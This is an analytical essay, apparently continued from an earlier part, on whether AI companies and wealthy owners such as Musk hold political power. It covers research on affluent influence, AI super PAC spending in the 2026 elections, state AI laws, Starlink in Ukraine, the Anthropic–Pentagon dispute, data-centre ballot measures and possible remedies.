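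policy change = constant + a × average support + b × affluent support + c × group alignment

When average citizens' support was the only predictor, *a* was 0.64. In the full equation it fell to 0.03, so their support made almost no difference once the equation allowed for the other two predictors. The number for affluent people, *b*, was 0.76, and the number for interest groups, *c*, was 0.56. A change had an 18 per cent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it, and a 45 per cent chance if four in five did. Many journalists reported that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page did not draw that conclusion. Their equation explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

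### The dispute over the result

Bashir (2015) doubted that any equation could separate the influence of two groups whose opinions were so similar. He simulated data in which average citizens had a true influence of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, and found that the method still showed them having almost none in over 20 per cent of trials. Gilens and Page rejected this test, partly because they thought his data did not match theirs.

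*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) instead counted how often middle-income and affluent people got their way. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 per cent of the policies. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53 per cent) and the middle-income group 87 times (47 per cent).

That nearly even split overstates the middle's influence, because American institutions make it easier to block a change than to pass one, and the middle wanted to block 107 of the 185 changes. If every change had a one-in-three chance of passing whatever anyone thought, the middle would have won about 97 times (107 × ⅔ + 78 × ⅓), ten more than it did. Branham and colleagues also report that 37 per cent of the changes favoured only by the affluent passed, against 26 per cent of those favoured only by the middle. The affluent got 15 conservative changes over the middle's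 objections, but also 8 liberal ones, and one of their wins was access to an abortion pill.

The newest criticism concerns earlier work in which Gilens looked only at policies where support among two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this restriction created Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears in the combined data. The invented figures below show how this can happen, assuming each filled cell contains the same number of policies.

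| Support among poorer people | Chance of adoption if the affluent like the policy more | Chance if poorer people like it more | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | No such policies | 30% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| 70% | No such policies | 30% | 30% |

In both middle columns, 20 points more support among poorer people raises the chance of adoption by 10 points, but the combined column makes it look as if their opinion doesn't matter.

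The 2014 equation used all the policies, so it avoids this problem. Enns objects that its result depends heavily on how much of the similarity between income groups' opinions comes from survey error, which nobody knows. When he treated the public as a single group, its opinion predicted policy at least as well as business groups' positions did.

In *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, Gilens had answered an earlier version of this criticism by distinguishing influence from agreement. Citizens who happen to want what the powerful want will get it, but have no power of their own.

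Some findings hold despite the dispute. Organised interests affect policy in both Gilens and Page's analysis and Enns's. When the affluent and the middle disagree, the affluent get the policies they want somewhat more often, though this may not be because politicians listen to them more. But none of this research measures the influence of billionaires. Enns points out that a family at the 90th income percentile could be two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. He thinks the superrich probably have undue influence, but says these data cannot test that.

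### AI money in the November 2026 elections

American law lets companies and individuals give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. The AI industry has two main networks of super PACs, which disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, which has received money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes state AI laws. Public First supports safety rules and received $20 million from Anthropic.

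*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts total spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million. Cryptocurrency accounts for $170 million of that, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

The opponents of regulation got their most prominent win in a New York congressional primary in June, when Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher. The two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The money may not have decided the race, because Lasher also had the support of the district's retiring congressman. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

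The networks then became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes them changing tactics after a backlash from both parties. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans the AI committees backed also lost. Public First, which is itself partly funded by AI money, celebrated "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

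Committees can improve their record by backing candidates who were already likely to win. Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network, claimed success in 86 of its 93 races. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half its money went to backing losers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won his Senate race although Fairshake spent heavily against him, as part of an industry total of $64 million.

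A super PAC can also influence politicians without winning elections. If senators think that voting for an AI law could bring $10 million of attack ads against them, some will avoid the vote, and spending records won't show why. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency committees' power in Congress came from this fear, and that their defeats have reduced it. The same may be true of the AI committees, but one election isn't enough evidence to tell.

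### State AI laws and the attempts to override them

Technology companies have also tried to get the federal government to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large developers and investors favoured such a ban, while state attorneys general from both parties opposed it. On 1 July the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters tried to add a similar measure to a defence bill that autumn and failed again.

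They had more success with the president. In December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, had promoted the policy. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override the states. Three major state laws were still standing in early December. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

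| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days, respect whistleblower protections |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

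Illinois passed its law seven months after Trump's order, so the threat of lawsuits did not deter it. These laws are a defeat for the companies that wanted no state rules, but the industry did weaken them. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 after OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. New York's governor cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which Anthropic takes in every eight minutes or less at its third-quarter rate.

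The companies did not all want the same thing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. A developer that already publishes a safety framework loses little from a law requiring one, and may gain if its competitors must publish one too.

Companies can also shape how legislators think before a bill exists. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified for a total of 15 hours. The participants came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Some used claims about what AI would do to argue for particular rules, and dismissed alternatives as unworkable or even anti-American. The hearings show that the industry had access to legislators, but not that it got the rules it wanted. Former insiders who criticised the companies also testified at the last hearing.

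### Musk in government

Elon Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to support Trump. In January 2025 Trump put him in charge of cutting the federal government through a new body called the Department of Government Efficiency. Its staff gained access to sensitive government databases and helped shut down the US Agency for International Development, which had distributed most American foreign aid. They also cut staff at agencies that regulated Musk's own companies.

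This was real power over the country, far beyond cars and rockets. Nobody had elected Musk, and the Senate had not confirmed him. It is very unlikely that he would have got the job without his wealth, though his fame, his social network and his record of running companies also helped.

It did not last. In April 2025 Musk and groups he funded spent over $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and their candidate lost by about ten percentage points. Musk left the government at the end of May, close to the 130-day limit for temporary officials. He then attacked Trump's budget bill, and Trump threatened to cancel the federal contracts of Musk's companies. Congress passed the bill despite Musk's opposition, ending a tax credit that had helped Tesla sell cars. Musk announced a new political party but did not follow through, and he later made peace with Trump.

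Musk's power depended on the president's support, which he lost when the two men disagreed. But some effects of that power, such as the closure of an agency, remained after he left.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Musk had influenced a war before he held any office. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet service of his company SpaceX. That September, Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with sea drones guided through Starlink. The service did not work near occupied Crimea, and Musk refused an urgent request to switch it on. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". American sanctions also limited what companies could do in Crimea.

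In 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had gone further that same month and ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The refusal over Crimea is undisputed, and by itself shows that one owner's decision can limit what an army does.

Governments have since gained some control over Starlink. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for the service in Ukraine under a contract that gave it a say in how the service worked. In February 2026, at Ukraine's request, SpaceX blocked unregistered terminals that Russian troops were using. But Ukraine still has no substitute of similar size, so it depends on SpaceX keeping its promises.

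Musk had influence in this case because he owned something an army could not replace. He didn't need to lobby anyone or pay for a campaign. A robot maker could gain similar power if hospitals or armies relied on machines that only it could update.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

If AI companies already ruled the United States, its government could hardly punish one of them. The conflict between Anthropic and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) is a test of whether they do.

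In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 it demanded that the company allow "every lawful use" of its Claude models, as Open Magazine's *The Claude War* recounts. Anthropic was willing to support military work but refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon said it would label the company a supply chain risk. The label normally applies to suppliers with links to foreign adversaries, and it bars military contractors from using the product in their work for the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., and in March Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, temporarily blocked the government's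 measures.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the Pentagon had punished the company for publicly criticising the government's position during contract negotiations and had not acted on a credible threat. On 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington decided the other, narrower case for the government. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that the judges thought national security concerns justified excluding Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain.

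Neither side could command the other. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the government stopped being its customer. The punishment did not cripple the company, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 85 times the full value of the contract. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because OpenAI was ready to replace it, although Trump gave the military six months to stop using Claude, which suggests that the switch was not easy. The government would have been in a much weaker position if there had been only one developer. Competition among developers therefore protects the state from the companies, as well as customers from high prices.

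Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a "warning shot". Some people will object that a private company tried to limit what an elected government could do with a weapon, and others that a government tried to ruin a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance. Courts restrained the government in one case and supported it in the other, which is some evidence that neither the firms nor the president fully controlled the courts.

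### Voters against data centres

AI companies also lost to local voters. On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

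The result overstates how unpopular data centres are across the country, because such measures reach the ballot mainly where people already oppose a data centre. A company that loses in one town can also build in another. But data centres need land, power and permits, which gives local voters leverage that people have over few other parts of the industry. If hundreds of towns refused, construction would become slower and more expensive.

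### Robot makers and the party-state in China

China shows that great wealth and advanced technology do not always give their owners political power. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised financial regulators. Days later they stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from selling more than $30 billion of shares. The government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion the next year, and Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

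The companies that make most of the world's humanoid robots work under the same system and depend on the state for permits, finance and many early orders. In 2025 the government announced a fund that it hoped would attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) for robotics, AI and other technologies. Local governments support centres that buy humanoids to collect training data. When Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in February 2025, the guests included Ma and the founder of Unitree.

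Robot makers do have some influence in China. Officials want national champions and compete to attract factories, so a successful company can get subsidies and favourable rules. But its owner cannot fund an opposition party, or count on a court to overrule the leadership as Anthropic could in California.

This is a poor model for anyone who fears concentrated power, since the Communist Party has far more of it than any American company. Citizens can find a government strong enough to control the owners of technology just as hard to control as those owners. Chinese law also requires companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies, so a family worried about what its robot's maker can see would have to worry about the state too.

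### Influence over an industry and rule over a country

Nearly every large industry influences its own regulation. Farmers win subsidies and carmakers win delays to emissions limits, but few people would say they rule the country. Ruling means deciding matters far outside one's own business, in ways others cannot easily reverse.

Following the sociologist Max Weber, Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. By this definition, the 99–1 Senate vote shows that the firms lacked power, though the smaller fines in New York show that they had some. Stead and Hobbs call concentration of power extreme only if it also permanently disempowers most people.

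| Decision | Did it reach beyond the industry? | Who could reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fines in the RAISE Act | No | New York's legislature |
| The December 2025 order against state AI laws | Partly, since it also limits what states can do for their residents | Trump or a later president |
| Cuts by Musk's team | Yes | Congress, the president and the courts, though slowly |
| Refusal of Starlink near Crimea | Yes | At the time, in practice, only Musk |

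None of these decisions amounts to private rule. The Starlink case comes closest, because no public body made the decision and Ukraine could not get the service elsewhere. Musk's job in government affected many more people, but Trump could end it whenever he liked.

The two kinds of power can also merge. A company that writes the rules for its own industry could use them to keep out competitors until a government had no other supplier, and Zingales's loop would then have led to something closer to rule. Winning a weaker repair law would be ordinary influence for a robot maker, but being able to switch off a city's police robots to stop an investigation would be rule.

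### Limits on spending, secrecy and conflicts of interest

The most direct remedy would be to limit how much anyone may spend on elections. Britain caps a party's national campaign spending at about £34 million. The US Supreme Court has held since 1976 that limits on independent campaign spending violate free speech, and it extended this protection to companies in 2010. In 2024, Maine's voters approved a $5,000 limit on donations to super PACs, but a federal judge blocked it the next year. A strict national limit in the US would therefore need a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Supreme Court. It also would not address the Starlink case, in which no money changed hands.

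Disclosure is easier to defend in court, but it works only if voters can trace the money before they vote. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept found that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The Federal Election Commission enforces those rules, but in spring 2025 it fell below the four members it needs to penalise anyone. A law requiring committees to name the people behind such companies within a day or two would help if the commission had enough members to enforce it.

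Protected whistleblowers could reveal what financial records don't show, such as a hidden function in a model or a plan to withdraw a service from a government. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to deal with such risks. An engineer who learned that a robot maker was secretly favouring a candidate might not qualify. Broader protection would have to cover contractors and allow reports to more than one authority, because a company might influence any single one.

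Conflict-of-interest rules address the problem that Musk's job created. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials, including temporary ones like Musk, to take part in decisions that affect their own finances. But the White House let Musk decide when to step aside, and his financial disclosure was confidential. The White House also gave Sacks waivers to work on AI policy despite his investments. Congress could require public disclosure from any adviser with real power and let an independent office decide on waivers. These rules could discourage people with useful expertise from entering government, though someone who sold the relevant shares first could still serve.

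Stronger conflict-of-interest rules look the most achievable of these remedies, since Congress can pass them without challenging the Supreme Court. But they would not limit the firms' power over infrastructure. To do that, a government would need contracts that prevent a supplier from withdrawing service at a critical moment, and a second supplier that could take over.

### Signs that wealth is or is not becoming rule

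Researchers could start by measuring the opinions of the very rich, which Gilens and Page could not do. They could survey several hundred people with fortunes above $100 million, compare their answers with the general public's, and track which policies governments adopt over the next four years. They should include proposals that never reached a vote, because keeping an issue off the agenda is also a form of power. Enns suggests linking donations to how legislators behave, which could show whether money changes votes or goes to politicians who already agree with the donor.

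The new state laws will provide an early test. If New York fines a large developer in 2027 or 2028 and the developer pays and changes its practices, that will show the state can enforce its rules. If Congress overrides the laws against the wishes of most voters, soon after heavy spending by the companies, that will be better evidence that their spending influences policy, though only policy on one industry.

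Evidence that the firms rule would be more dramatic. A company might ignore a final court order because the government could not function without its systems, or its owner might block a tax or an investigation by threatening to switch off a service. Voters might remove the owner's allies from office, yet the owner's decisions would remain in force. But if a legislature taxed AI profits heavily over the owners' objections and kept the tax for ten years, it would be hard to argue that the owners ruled.
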